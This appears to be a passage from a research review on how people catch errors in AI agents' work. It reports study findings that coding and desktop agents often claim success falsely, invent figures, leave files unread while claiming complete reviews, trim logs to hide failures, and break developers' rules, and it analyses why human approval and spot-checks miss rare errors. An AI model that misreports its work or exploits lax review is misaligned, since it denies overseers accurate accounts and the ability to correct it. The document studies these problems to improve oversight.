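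Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's software classified 35.3% of all claims as unsupported by the log, but they draw no conclusion from this figure. Simple rules settled some of the claims, and a language model judged about half. The researchers checked 99 of the model's verdicts by hand and agreed with 55. Of these 99 claims, the model accepted 66 and the human coder accepted 36. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.185. Because the model accepted more claims than the coder did, the researchers think the true rate of unsupported claims is higher than 35.3%, but the model's verdicts are too unreliable to show how much higher.

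In a later study, *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) relied on human judgement instead. One researcher checked each of 435 reports from SWE-chat against the log, and another verified the result. The study found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37.2%). Its other figures imply that about a fifth of the individual claims were faulty.

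These claims range from a wrong file count to a failed delivery. Baumann and colleagues cite an analysis by the research organisation Transluce that found agents oversold their success in only 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions. The gap is too wide to be chance, and most likely reflects how serious a false claim had to be for the researchers to count it.

Some agents also do much better on particular tasks. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested whether coding agents follow written rules. Two commercial agents ran the tests before their final message in all 288 steps whose tool calls the author could read, though the tasks asked for new tests, which makes running them hard to forget. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) gave 14 agent configurations small coding jobs with a tempting shortcut, running each configuration 12 times. Most had no runs in which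 they both took the shortcut and reported the job as done.

Agents' admissions of failure seem far more reliable than their claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026), a test of agents that build other agents, found nine final reports that the record did not support, and in all nine the agent claimed to have finished. In another 21 reports, the agent admitted partial completion or failure, and the record contradicted none of them. A user with little time should therefore check claims of completion first.

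### Failures that end in a claim of success

Computer-use agents can make the same kind of false claim. In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) ran an agent using the model qwen3.7-plus on 361 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary desktop work such as editing spreadsheets and changing settings. The agent fully solved 290 of them.

| How the run ended | Fully solved | Not fully solved |
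|---|---|---|
| Agent claimed success | 267 | 64 |
| No claim of success | 23 | 7 |

The agent ended 64 of the 71 failures (90%) by claiming success, and in 61 of those it mentioned no obstacle. It ran out of steps in six others, and a content filter stopped the remaining one. The agent had a command for declaring failure but never used it.

The agents' claims of success were correct 81% of the time, but they were less reliable in longer runs. They were correct in 88% of runs that ended within ten steps and 41% of runs that took more than fifty. People are also least likely to watch or reread long runs in full.

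The agent's instructions probably made it less likely to report failure. They limited the failure command to unrecoverable errors and told the agent not to question an earlier check of whether the task was possible. That check correctly rejected 20 impossible tasks but wrongly approved seven others. In four of those seven, the agent concluded in its reasoning that the task was impossible but still deferred to the check.

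Some of the 71 runs may also have been labeled failures wrongly or too harshly. Any score below 0.99 counted as a failure, even if the work was partly correct, and at least one run failed because the benchmark's scoring program crashed. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, examined 150 failures from five benchmarks and found that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong. If that rate applied here, about 11 of the 71 would not be real failures, but most of the false claims would remain.

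Kumar and colleagues contrast this agent with a weaker one, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, which they say admitted failure 142 times. That contrast is doubtful, because these "admissions" seem to come from runs that reached the step limit. The weaker agent claimed success in 214 of its 361 runs and reached the step limit in the other 147.

The traces often contained signs of trouble that the agents left out of their final reports. One agent wrote "Wait, I've been going in circles" during a run that it later declared complete. Remarks that the agent was changing its approach or that something wasn't working appeared in 59 of the 71 failures, but also in 131 of the 290 successes. A user who rejected every run with such a remark would catch 83% of the failures but also reject 45% of the successes. The remarks are a good reason to look more closely, but only 31% of the runs that contained one had failed.

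Other failures gave no such sign. The researchers built an automatic alarm triggered by signs such as long runs and repeated screens. At a setting that wrongly flagged 6.6% of successful runs, it detected 42% of failures overall but none of the five in document editing and media playback. The failures it missed were mostly short, uneventful runs that ended in a confident wrong claim. Nobody used the agent's output in this study, so it shows what errors users would receive but not how many they would catch.

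### Errors that developers objected to

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, studied how problems come to light in 20,574 sessions of real work, 5,785 from SWE-chat and 14,789 from another tool. A language model searched the sessions for misalignment, meaning a breakdown that the developer had corrected or complained about. A second pass removed cases without good evidence, leaving 16,118. Human reviewers judged 93% of a sample of these to be genuine.

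| Form of misalignment | Share of cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking the developer's explicit rules | 38.3% | Turning a minimal database change into a full migration |
| Misreading what the developer wants | 27.0% | Building the wrong kind of page navigation |
| Reporting its own work inaccurately | 22.6% | Claiming a deployment succeeded when it had not |
| Writing faulty code | 17.8% | Adding a test with the wrong expected result |
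| Misdiagnosing the project | 11.6% | Blaming old settings for errors in current files |
| Doing more than the developer asked | 10.2% | Editing slides when asked why one looked different |
| Running commands incorrectly | 2.9% | Using a command that the system does not support |

The shares add up to more than 100% because a case could have several labels. In over a quarter of the inaccurate reports, the agent had also broken one of the developer's rules and reported that it had followed the rule.

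In most cases (90.5%), the only harm to the developer was extra effort or lost trust. Another 8.4% caused damage that was easy to undo, and eleven cases caused damage that was hard to undo. In one of those eleven, an agent's changes to a login service destroyed user data.

The records show a resolution for only 1,504 cases (9.3%). In 91.5% of these, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected. The developer took over in 5.5%, and the agent corrected itself in 3.0%. The last figure understates how often agents correct themselves, because a case entered the data only if the developer had objected, which excludes most mistakes that an agent noticed and repaired first. Some of the 90.7% of cases without a visible resolution were also resolved, since developers are more likely to report a failure than to confirm that something now works.

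Yang and colleagues studied 286 disputes in which a developer challenged an agent's claim and the agent admitted it was wrong. The median dispute took three more messages from the developer and 5.6 minutes of agent activity, and a tenth took over half an hour. These times exclude the developer's reading and thinking.

Between February 2025 and April 2026, the rate of misalignment per developer message fell, but inaccurate reports made up a growing share of the remaining cases. This suggests that agents' accounts of their work improved more slowly than their code. False reports did not necessarily become more common, because the overall rate was falling.

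### Six types of error that users miss

The errors in these records and in the experiments can be sorted by what a user would need to see to catch them. One mistake can belong to several types.

| Type | Example | Evidence that would reveal it | Whether a usual trace holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| False completion | An agent reports uploading its changes but has only checked their status | The command that does the work, and its result | Yes, but as a missing entry |
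| Invented or estimated value | An agent reports adding 62 tests after a handful of edits | The source of the number, or a new count | Sometimes |
| Unstated assumption | A developer asks for pages, and the agent builds endless scrolling | The agent's choice beside the user's intention | Only the choice, if the agent mentions it |
| Incomplete search | An agent claims to have reviewed every file but never opened some | A full list of files beside the ones it opened | Often only the opened files |
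| Wrong filter or place | An agent edits the settings page instead of the requested card | The location or filter beside the request | Usually, in an entry that looks routine |
| Untested requirement | An agent's database repair skips some tables that need it | A test of the skipped case | No, unless somebody ran that test |

A false report of completion is as hard to spot in a trace as any other omission, and the agent can also remove evidence from the trace. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent ran a program that checks code for errors but kept only the line with the number of files checked. The trace therefore showed a real check of the right files but not its result. The agent reported "All clean", and a later check found a formatting error.

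Users are more likely to question a wrong number if it looks odd. One agent added four items to a six-item to-do list but reported that the list had grown to 14. The user asked how it had grown so suddenly, and the agent recounted and found ten. An estimated youth ticket price gives the user no such reason to ask. Linking each number to its source would help in both cases, and users would have reason to doubt any number without a link.

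An agent can appear to behave normally while relying on a wrong assumption it hasn't stated. Kumar and colleagues describe a document-editing task in which the agent carried out its plan correctly, but the plan was based on wrong assumptions about the required style. The result would have scored 0.29. When the researchers gave the same agent the right content, it scored 0.99. A user who read the plan could have noticed the problem, but only if they knew which style was required.

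In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents running on twelve models to review sets of files, such as a software project or a collection of proofs. A file counted as read if the agent saw even one line unique to that file. Even by this standard, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs. They claimed a complete review in 52.8% of those incomplete runs and did not mention the unread files in another 27.5%.

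The researchers had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted an incomplete review missed even more, 76.8%, but their users knew to keep looking. Smyth and colleagues made the tasks demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce false claims, so the rates are probably higher than in everyday reviews. A simple count, such as "31 of 40 files opened", would show that a review was incomplete without anyone having to judge its quality. Web searches are harder to check this way because nobody has a full list of the pages an agent should have visited.

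Errors are easy to miss when an agent does real work in the wrong place. One agent combined two versions of a project, passed 225 tests and reported "Done," but it had uploaded the result to the main project instead of the contributor's copy, where it was needed for the pull request. The user noticed only because the pull request still showed conflicts. The apartment search in Highland Park was the same kind of error. In both cases the trace included the location, but the user had to compare it with the request. Some traces lack even that information. Dong and colleagues note that recorded runs can omit decisive visual evidence.

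Reading the trace carefully may not be enough to tell whether an untested requirement was met. One agent tried to repair a plugin that froze at startup, then tested it with a simulated version of its host program. The test passed in 19 milliseconds and the agent said the plugin should start normally, but it froze again when the user tried it. As with the ignored refund, there was no evidence of the error until somebody ran the right test. A trace can still help by showing what the agent tested, so the user can work out which tests are missing.

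Yang and colleagues also built an AI checker that compares a report with the log. When given a list of common kinds of false claim, it found 87% of the faulty claims in the annotated reports, while the same model found 60% when asked only to look for unfaithful claims. About 9% of the claims the guided checker flagged were not faulty. This suggests that a reader who knows what to look for can find many false claims in a log. But the researchers excluded claims that the records could not settle, so the 87% does not apply to errors that leave no evidence.

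### What the logs cannot show

A log of complaints contains only the errors that somebody noticed, so it cannot show the share of errors that people catch. In the SWE-chat sessions with Claude Code, developers objected after about 46% of their messages and interrupted the agent in about 4.5% of turns. These users were clearly paying attention, but their objections could cover most of the agent's errors or only a small fraction of them.

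A developer's silence is also ambiguous, because they may have checked the work and found it correct, not read it, repaired a mistake by hand, or given up. The log does not record where they looked. Baumann and colleagues show how much missing sessions could matter. A language model gave the recorded sessions an average success rating of 73.2 out of 100. If 20% of all sessions had been abandoned without a record and were counted as zero, the average would be 58.6.

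Yang and colleagues got their 37.2% by reading a random sample of reports, so the figure doesn't depend on users' complaints. But they did not report how many of the false claims the users had noticed. They based their categories of false claim on a different set of cases, taken from Tang and colleagues' annotations, in which a user had objected and the agent had admitted the mistake. The categories may therefore underrepresent the errors that are hardest to see.

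People discover some errors, like the software defects that Patel and colleagues collected, only long after the session ends, and they never discover others. If a family buys aquarium passes because of a slightly wrong estimate and never checks the calculation, the log shows a completed task and a satisfied user.

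## Interviews and observation of developers checking agents at work

Interviews and observation can fill some of the gaps in session logs, such as why a developer stopped checking.

### Seventeen developers on their own practice

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 people who used coding agents at work. The interviews, in July and August 2025, lasted about an hour each. The researchers wanted heavy users and started with professional contacts, who suggested others. Twelve of the 17 used agents daily. The researchers worked at Microsoft, and so did 12 of the participants, largely because confidentiality agreements made developers elsewhere reluctant to talk.

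Interviews like these can show that a practice exists and why people think it makes sense, but not how common it is among developers in general or how well it works. Interviewees can't report errors they never noticed, and the people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed about their lapses in checking had recognised those lapses only in retrospect.

The developers described work at four points:

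- *Control set in advance.* They wrote standing instructions about the project, restricted the agent's tools and listed things it must never delete. One called the instructions file "the most important asset", while another had barely touched the default settings.
- *Joint planning.* They had the agent draft a plan, questioned it, and split the job into pieces small enough to test separately. One developer wrote the crucial lines of code personally when the agent kept missing the point.
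- *Monitoring during the run.* They rarely did this. On production software they mostly gave agents small tasks, which one developer said took about a minute or less, so there was little to watch.
- *Review afterward.* They talked about this most. They read the changed code, ran tests and asked the agent for corrections.

This division partly reflects the interviews, in which the interviewers asked about each stage in turn. But the developers gave reasons that connect the stages. They planned carefully to leave themselves less to review, and watching the agent seemed unnecessary when tasks were small.

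The few developers who did monitor their agents relied on rough cues, such as a run that took unusually long. Kumar and colleagues' study of desktop tasks gives that cue some support, since agents' claims of success were much less reliable in long runs. But noticing trouble didn't always help. One developer found that a straying agent seldom got back on track, and preferred to stop it, rewrite the request and start again.

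The developers reviewed code more or less closely depending on what it was for. One said of serious software, "I read every single line," while another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a demo. Reviewing was slow because they hadn't written the code, and one spent quite a while working out how to change a font size. They also had to review the code again after each correction, because the agent might have changed something else.

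To save time, the developers used four shortcuts.

| Shortcut | Work it avoids | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Judging the work by the agent's plan | Following what the agent did | Steps it skipped or carried out wrongly |
| Accepting code that passes its tests | Reading the code | Requirements that no test covers |
| Skimming the output and the agent's summary | Reading everything | Mistakes that look ordinary |
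| Trusting the agent on unfamiliar technology | Learning the technology | Anything only an expert would recognise |

Several developers said that relying on tests works only if the tests are good. One argued that people should take full responsibility for the tests and then ignore the code, which is much safer than accepting whatever tests the agent writes.

Trusting the agent on unfamiliar technology is harder to defend. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line, but said, "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works." In a survey, this would probably count as a thorough review. Another developer gave the same request to two agents and felt more confident when their answers matched. Comparing answers helps only if the agents tend to make different mistakes, since two agents that both overlooked the aquarium's residency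 box would give the same wrong price.

### Four engineers and one script

Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026), in *I'm Not Reading All of That*, watched four engineers use an agent and then tested what the engineers remembered. The participants came from a large software company in the Philippines, and their experience ranged from under one year to over ten. The researchers supplied the task rather than using the engineers' own work. They had already loaded a request for a script that would find a particular Excel file and copy data from it into a new workbook.

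The engineers paid most attention at the start. Three inspected the files before sending the request and also read the planning conversation closely. While the agent was writing and running the code, two looked away from the screen. A third engineer said "I'm not reading all of that" when faced with a long stretch of text.

Afterward, the engineers answered questions without access to the code. None knew how many functions the script contained, and only two could explain what the first one did. Catalan and colleagues take this as evidence of shallow engagement that could let errors through. The answers strongly suggest that the engineers hadn't studied the code, but they are weak evidence that the engineers would miss an error, because someone can check a spreadsheet carefully without counting the functions in a script.

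The engineer who refused to read everything was also the one who noticed inconsistencies in the output and had the agent fix them. The researchers planted no errors, so they could not test whether the other three would have caught one. The study also can't show how attention changes over a normal working day, because it covered only four people doing one set task with a researcher in the room.

### A laboratory that checks agents' methods

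*The Oversight Fallacy*, a report by Passi and Singh for the research institute Data & Society, describes fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. Passi and Singh chose a scientific setting because scientists have to justify their methods as well as their results, which makes their judgements easier to observe. Passi also worked on the interviews with the 17 developers, so the two studies are not fully independent.

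The laboratory team tests coding agents on ordinary research tasks. They examine the results and logs afterward rather than watching the agents live. Since evaluating agents is their job, they probably check more thoroughly than scientists who just want an answer.

In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. That fly happened to be close to the group average, so the answer fell within the permitted margin. The lead researcher, whom the report calls Ryo, described the answer as "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

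Suppose three flies move at 10, 14 and 18 millimetres per second. Their average and median speeds are both 14. If the speeds are instead 10, 11 and 21, the average is still 14 but the median is 11. A method that confuses the average with the median would give the right answer for the first group and the wrong one for the second, and someone who checked only the first answer would have no warning of this. Most of the experiments that used finished answers would also count it as correct to accept the first answer.

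Ryo also used a quick visual check on a task that involved labelling when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging. A walking fly's left and right front legs alternate, so when their positions are plotted, one line should rise as the other falls. If it doesn't, the agent has probably used the wrong data or processed it incorrectly. This spot check relies on knowledge of flies rather than on the agent's account of its work.

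Even this check can miss an error. Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that moves data between the two languages can shift every label by one video frame. If a leg changes between ground and air every ten frames on average, the shift makes about one label in ten wrong, but the plot still looks plausible.

The team also debated how much of the scientific method to write into a request. A detailed request leaves the agent fewer chances to go wrong, but the person writing it may end up doing the most important part of the work. The 17 developers had a similar problem with planning, because they didn't always know in advance how much detail an agent needed.

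Passi and Singh selected these cases to argue that users need better tools and more support from their organisations. The cases show in detail how a plausible result can hide a bad method, but not how often this happens or how often teams miss it.

### What approval and interruption figures count

Usage data cover far more people than interviews do, but they record what people did without explaining why. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives figures for the company's own coding agent, which traditionally asked for permission before running commands. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reposts an earlier Anthropic study, which The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* also covers. Baumann and colleagues provide figures from developers who chose to publish their sessions.

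| What users did | How often | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Approved a permission prompt | 97% of prompts | Anthropic |
| Rejected a proposed plan | 39% of plans | Anthropic |
| Started with permission prompts bypassed | 25% of interactive sessions | Anthropic |
| Approved every action automatically, new users | About 20% of sessions | The Decoder |
| Interrupted the agent, new users | 5% of turns | The Greek Courier |
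| Interrupted the agent, experienced users | About 9% of turns | The Greek Courier |
| Interrupted the agent, published sessions | 4.5% of turns | Baumann and colleagues |
| Deleted the agent's code before saving a change to the project | 29.8% of lines | Baumann and colleagues |

None of these is a rate of catching errors. Suppose that a share p of turns contains an error, and that users interrupt a share H of those turns and a share F of the sound ones. The interruption rate is then

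$$I = pH + (1-p)F.$$

Researchers can get the interruption rate, I, from the logs, but the hit rate, H, could be almost anything unless they also know p and F. Three invented users, each with an interruption rate of 5%, show how much hit rates can differ.

| Out of 1,000 turns | Turns with an error | Errors interrupted | Sound turns interrupted | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User A | 50 | 50 | 0 | 100% |
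| User B | 200 | 40 | 10 | 20% |
| User C | 20 | 2 | 48 | 10% |

People interrupt for many reasons besides errors. Baumann and colleagues found that 14.7% of interrupted turns ended just as the agent finished a plan, although the command that marks this moment made up only 0.1% of the agent's tool calls. Many of these users were probably changing direction before the agent had done anything wrong. Interruption rates also leave out errors that users catch later, such as when someone lets the agent finish and then repairs the file by hand.

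Experienced users interrupt the agent more often, but they also approve more of its actions automatically. They may interrupt more because they watch more closely, or because automatic approval removes the prompts where they could have said no. They may also give the agent harder tasks.

Developers kept 65.0% of the agent's lines in sessions where it wrote nearly all the code, compared with 55.9% in sessions where they shared the writing. Baumann and colleagues point out that the higher rate could mean that the agent's code was better or that developers checked it less carefully.

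Careful users could also produce the 97% approval rate, because most commands are harmless. If one prompt in 100 were dangerous, the 3% that users reject could include all of the dangerous commands or none. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributes inattentive clicking to "approval fatigue", but an approval rate alone cannot establish that.

In a test by Anthropic, a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with one for an obviously dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

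This is much stronger evidence of inattention than the approval rate, but the testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. The company also published the result to justify replacing most permission prompts with the automatic check, and did not report how often the testers refused safe commands. Users rejected 39% of plans, which suggests that they don't approve everything by reflex and fits the interviews, in which developers put a lot of effort into planning.

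### Spot-checking as economy and as a source of missed errors

In Dhanorkar and colleagues' study, one researcher at first saw the developers' shortcuts as risky and another saw them as a way of coping. After returning to the interviews, the team agreed that the shortcuts were imperfect but necessary for a good-enough review.

Passi and Singh cite a run in which five agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer one trivia question about presidents' birthplaces. Reading the messages would take about half an hour, far longer than most people would spend on the question.

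A check is worth its time if

$$p \times h \times L > t,$$

where p is the chance that the work contains an error, h the chance that the check finds it, L the time the error would cost if missed, and t the time the check takes. Suppose that 5% of an agent's results are wrong. A two-minute skim finds 15% of the errors and a 30-minute review finds 60%. The skim is worthwhile if an error would cost more than about four and a half hours, and the full review becomes the better choice at about 21 hours. These invented figures support what the developers said they did, skimming prototypes and reading important code line by line.

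Developers know how long a check takes but have to guess how much it finds. They may never learn of an error they missed, so a poor check can seem reliable for months. For instance, silent defects often got past people who had done extra checking and felt confident in their code.

Spot checks are also much more likely to find a mistake the agent repeats throughout a project than one it makes once. Suppose an agent changes 40 files and a developer opens eight at random. If only one file is faulty, the chance of opening it is 20%. If four are faulty, the chance of opening at least one is 61%. Developers can improve the odds by choosing files where a mistake is likely or would do the most damage. One developer did this by first checking the key features the agent had changed.

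The interviews cannot show how many errors the 17 developers missed by taking shortcuts, because nobody inspected the code they had accepted. Researchers could find out by having someone else fully review a random sample of the work that developers had only skimmed.

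## Experiments on rare errors

A developer whose agent is usually right may accept dozens of correct changes between faulty ones. Psychologists have studied rare targets mainly in pictures. People miss a larger share of targets when few pictures contain one, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect.

### Rare tools and rare cancers

In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search cluttered images somewhat like those on an airport baggage scanner. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) found almost the same pattern when 20 young adults looked for a tool among pictures of toys, clothes, birds and fruit. Ten of them could press a key to reverse their previous answer. The table gives false alarms, d′ and c for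 the other ten, with d′ and c calculated from their average rates.

| Images with a tool | Tools missed | False alarms | d′ | c | Tools missed with the correction key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.70% | 3.74 | 0.59 | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 0.22% | 3.73 | 0.99 | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 0.06% | 3.73 | 1.37 | 10% |

Sensitivity (d′) barely changed while the criterion (c) more than doubled, so people seem to have needed more evidence before they reported a tool. The d′ values match almost perfectly partly by luck, because each false-alarm rate is based on only four to seven false alarms.

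Fleck and Mitroff conclude from the corrections that people had often seen the tool but answered too quickly. They also conclude that prevalence has no effect when people can correct themselves. Ten people are too few to support this claim, and the share of tools they missed was still more than twice as large when tools were rare.

The pair also doubted that hasty key presses could explain missed tumours, since a radiologist spends 30 to 90 seconds on a scan. But radiologists seem to miss rare targets too. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 50 mammograms with known cancers and 50 without into the ordinary work of 14 radiologists over nine months. Cancer stayed rare, at about 1% of cases. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory session, where half had cancer.

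The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers at work and 12% in the laboratory. In the laboratory, all six found seven of the 15 cancers that the practice had missed. The false alarm rate was 20% at work and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that could be due to chance. These rates give a c of 0.16 at work and −0.28 in the laboratory. They also imply a lower d′ at work (1.37 compared with 1.79), but this estimate is rough because only one radiologist read each mammogram at work.

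The two settings differed in more than prevalence, because the radiologists in the laboratory knew they were in a study. Evans and colleagues argue that people should be more motivated when the patients seem real, which would make the measured effect smaller. But knowing that somebody was checking could also have made the radiologists more careful in the laboratory, and the study cannot separate that influence from prevalence.

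A particular kind of target can be much rarer than targets overall. Mitroff and Biggs studied this in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, using millions of searches from a game. Players found 92% of illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Similarly, an agent that fails in 5% of tasks may invent a price in only one task in a thousand.

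### What changes when targets are rare

Most of the evidence suggests that prevalence affects people's criterion (c) more than their sensitivity (d′). Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, found that c changed with prevalence but d′ did not. They also describe a quitting threshold, which determines how long people search before they answer that nothing is there. *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search* reports changes in both measures, but the change in c was far larger.

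People may also miss rare errors because their attention wanders. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) compared searches at 10% and 50% prevalence and attributed most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. Reviewers who miss errors for this reason need breaks more than reminders to be suspicious.

Feedback also affects the criterion. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, describe experiments with road hazards and blood cells. People became more reluctant to report a target when targets were rare, but only if they were told after each answer whether it was right. In some classification tasks without feedback, the effect reversed, and people began to count borderline cases as members of a category as it became rarer.

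Feedback probably matters because people learn from it how rare the targets are, but they can also learn this in other ways. Fleck and Mitroff gave no feedback but told participants the prevalence in advance. An agent's users get skewed feedback, because an error they accept often looks like a success, and this could make errors seem even rarer than they are.

### The ideal criterion

Someone who misses most rare errors may still be making a sensible choice. To turn the rule that Peh and colleagues give for rejecting an output into a criterion, put the peaks of the two bell curves at −d′/2 and +d′/2. At a point x on this scale, the evidence is $e^{d'x}$ times as likely to come from a wrong output as from a right one. Setting this equal to the rule's threshold, β, and solving for x gives

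$$c = \frac{\ln \beta}{d'}, \qquad \beta = \frac{1-p}{p} \times \frac{\text{cost of a false alarm}}{\text{cost of a miss}},$$

where p is the share of outputs that are wrong. The ideal user's hit rate is then the share of a standard bell curve that lies to the left of d′/2 − c. The table applies this to a user with a d′ of 1.5.

| Outputs that are wrong | Cost of a miss | Ideal c | Wrong outputs rejected | Right outputs rejected |
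|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Same as a false alarm | 0 | 77% | 23% |
| 20% | Same | 0.92 | 43% | 5% |
| 10% | Same | 1.46 | 24% | 1% |
| 2% | Same | 2.59 | 3% | 0.04% |
| 2% | 10 times a false alarm | 1.06 | 38% | 4% |
| 2% | 49 times a false alarm | 0 | 77% | 23% |

If 20 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, and missing an error is as bad as rejecting a good output, the ideal user catches fewer than one of the 20 errors. Catching more would mean rejecting so many good outputs that it would do more harm overall. If a miss is 49 times as bad as rejecting a good output, c returns to 0, and the ideal user catches about 15 of the 20 errors and rejects 222 good outputs.

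By the same formula, the criterion the radiologists used at work would have been ideal if missing a cancer were roughly 80 times as bad as a false alarm. Their 30% miss rate is therefore compatible with strongly wanting to find cancers.

Better sensitivity also matters more when errors are rare. Suppose a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. If half of the outputs are wrong, doubling d′ from 1.5 to 3 raises the ideal user's hit rate from 77% to 93%. If only 2% are wrong, it raises the hit rate from 3% to 58%. A display that helps people only a little in a balanced laboratory test could therefore be more useful in ordinary work, if it improves d′.

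### A field experiment on labelling

In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) tried to change people's criterion without changing how rare the targets were. They worked with DiagnosUs, an app whose users compete for small prizes by labelling medical images. In the experiment, 290 people judged whether white blood cells were blasts, a cancerous type.

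About a third of the images were test images. Participants saw the correct answer after each one, and their results on these images decided the prizes. The rest were ordinary images without feedback, and 20% of those showed blasts. The researchers randomly divided participants into four groups. Blasts appeared in 20% of the test images for two groups and in 50% for the other two. Within each pair, one group answered yes or no and the other gave a probability.

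When the test images were balanced, people missed fewer blasts and raised more false alarms, so the two error rates were much closer together. According to the paper's introduction, false alarms rise when targets are rare, but they fell in the paper's data.

The prizes may explain some of the shift. When only 20% of the prize-deciding images showed blasts, leaning toward "no" was a good way to win. The ordinary images were the same in all four groups, so the experiment shows how strongly feedback can shift people's answers but doesn't isolate the effect of rarity.

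Epping and colleagues also corrected the probabilities afterward. They used the test images, whose answers they knew, to find out how far people's estimates were off, and then adjusted each estimate p to a new value f with

$$\ln\frac{f}{1-f} = a \ln\frac{p}{1-p} + b.$$

Here b shifts all the estimates up or down, and a stretches or compresses them. The researchers could fit a and b to one person's answers or to the average of a group. The results below are for people whose test images were 20% blasts.

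| Source of the label | Blasts missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One person, no correction | 35–40% | 10–15% |
| One person's estimates, corrected | 58% | About 3% |
| Nine people's yes-or-no votes | 28% | Under 3% |
| Nine corrected estimates, averaged | About 55% | Under 3% |
| The same average, corrected again for the group | About 9% | About 3% |

Correcting each person separately made the misses worse, perhaps because each had judged too few test images for a stable correction. The group correction worked because the group's averages were wrong in a consistent direction. In one set of labels, among the images that the group rated 29% to 43% likely to be blasts, about 75% were blasts. The correction moved many of these ratings above 50%.

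Adding reviewers does not always help. Epping and colleagues reanalysed a laboratory experiment in which students missed 51.1% of blast cells when 10% of the images showed one. A majority vote of seven students missed more. If each reviewer is more likely to miss an error than to catch it, adding reviewers makes a majority vote more likely to miss it. A team that adds a second and third approver to an agent's work could have the same problem.

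### Bursts, probes and failed remedies

Warning people to be careful isn't enough. Fleck and Mitroff warned participants not to answer "absent" automatically, but the effect still appeared. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried in 2007, including slower responses and searching in pairs. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection, and they also raised false alarms.

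Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, scattered the extra targets through the task instead. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a T among Ls in 250 displays, a tenth of which contained a T. Adding 50 displays with a known T and pointing it out after each answer helped people find more of the real targets. False alarms did not detectably change.

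The researchers take the stable false alarms as evidence of better sensitivity. This is weak evidence because false alarms were so rare. If participants had simply become more willing to report a target, enough to raise the hit rate from 68% to 76%, false alarms would have risen only from 1% to about 1.8%. The researchers' eye-tracking experiment is stronger evidence. Its 32 participants inspected about as many items as before, but they overlooked fewer targets altogether and tended to look first at shapes resembling the letter that appeared most often in the extra displays. Another experiment suggested that the benefit came from making targets seem more common, not from the feedback alone.

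The benefit did not carry over from one target to another. When people searched for both T and O but every extra display contained the same letter, they became no better at finding the other letter.

Becker and colleagues also list remedies that failed. One was showing people which parts of a display they had not yet looked at, which neither made them search more thoroughly nor reduced the effect. An interface that marks unopened screenshots in an agent's trace might fail in the same way. Incentives look more promising. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that unequal rewards for different targets improved detection of the rare ones, and *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports gains from both measures.

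### How common errors were in the agent studies

Errors were common in the experiments on agents' work.

| Study | What people judged | Share with an error |
|---|---|---|
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, three summaries | Finished answers | Two thirds |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, combined display | Finished answers | Half |
| Zhang and colleagues | Finished answers | Half |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | First versions of programs | Two of every three tasks |
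| Hossain and colleagues | Requests for approval | Half |
| Yan | An assistant's actions | 7 of 18 |

None of these studies was designed to vary the share of errors, but Yan's did so by accident because the automated reviewer removed eight harmless prompts from one group. Overreach made up 7 of the 10 prompts in that group and 7 of the 18 in the group asked to approve every action. The low-prevalence effect predicts more blocking in the first group, but it blocked slightly less (54% compared with 60%). The difference could be due to chance, and overreach was far from rare in either group.

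Anthropic's test with paid testers came closer to everyday conditions, with one dangerous command per session. That dangerous commands were rare may help explain why refusals fell as sessions went on, but fatigue and habit could also have caused the decline.

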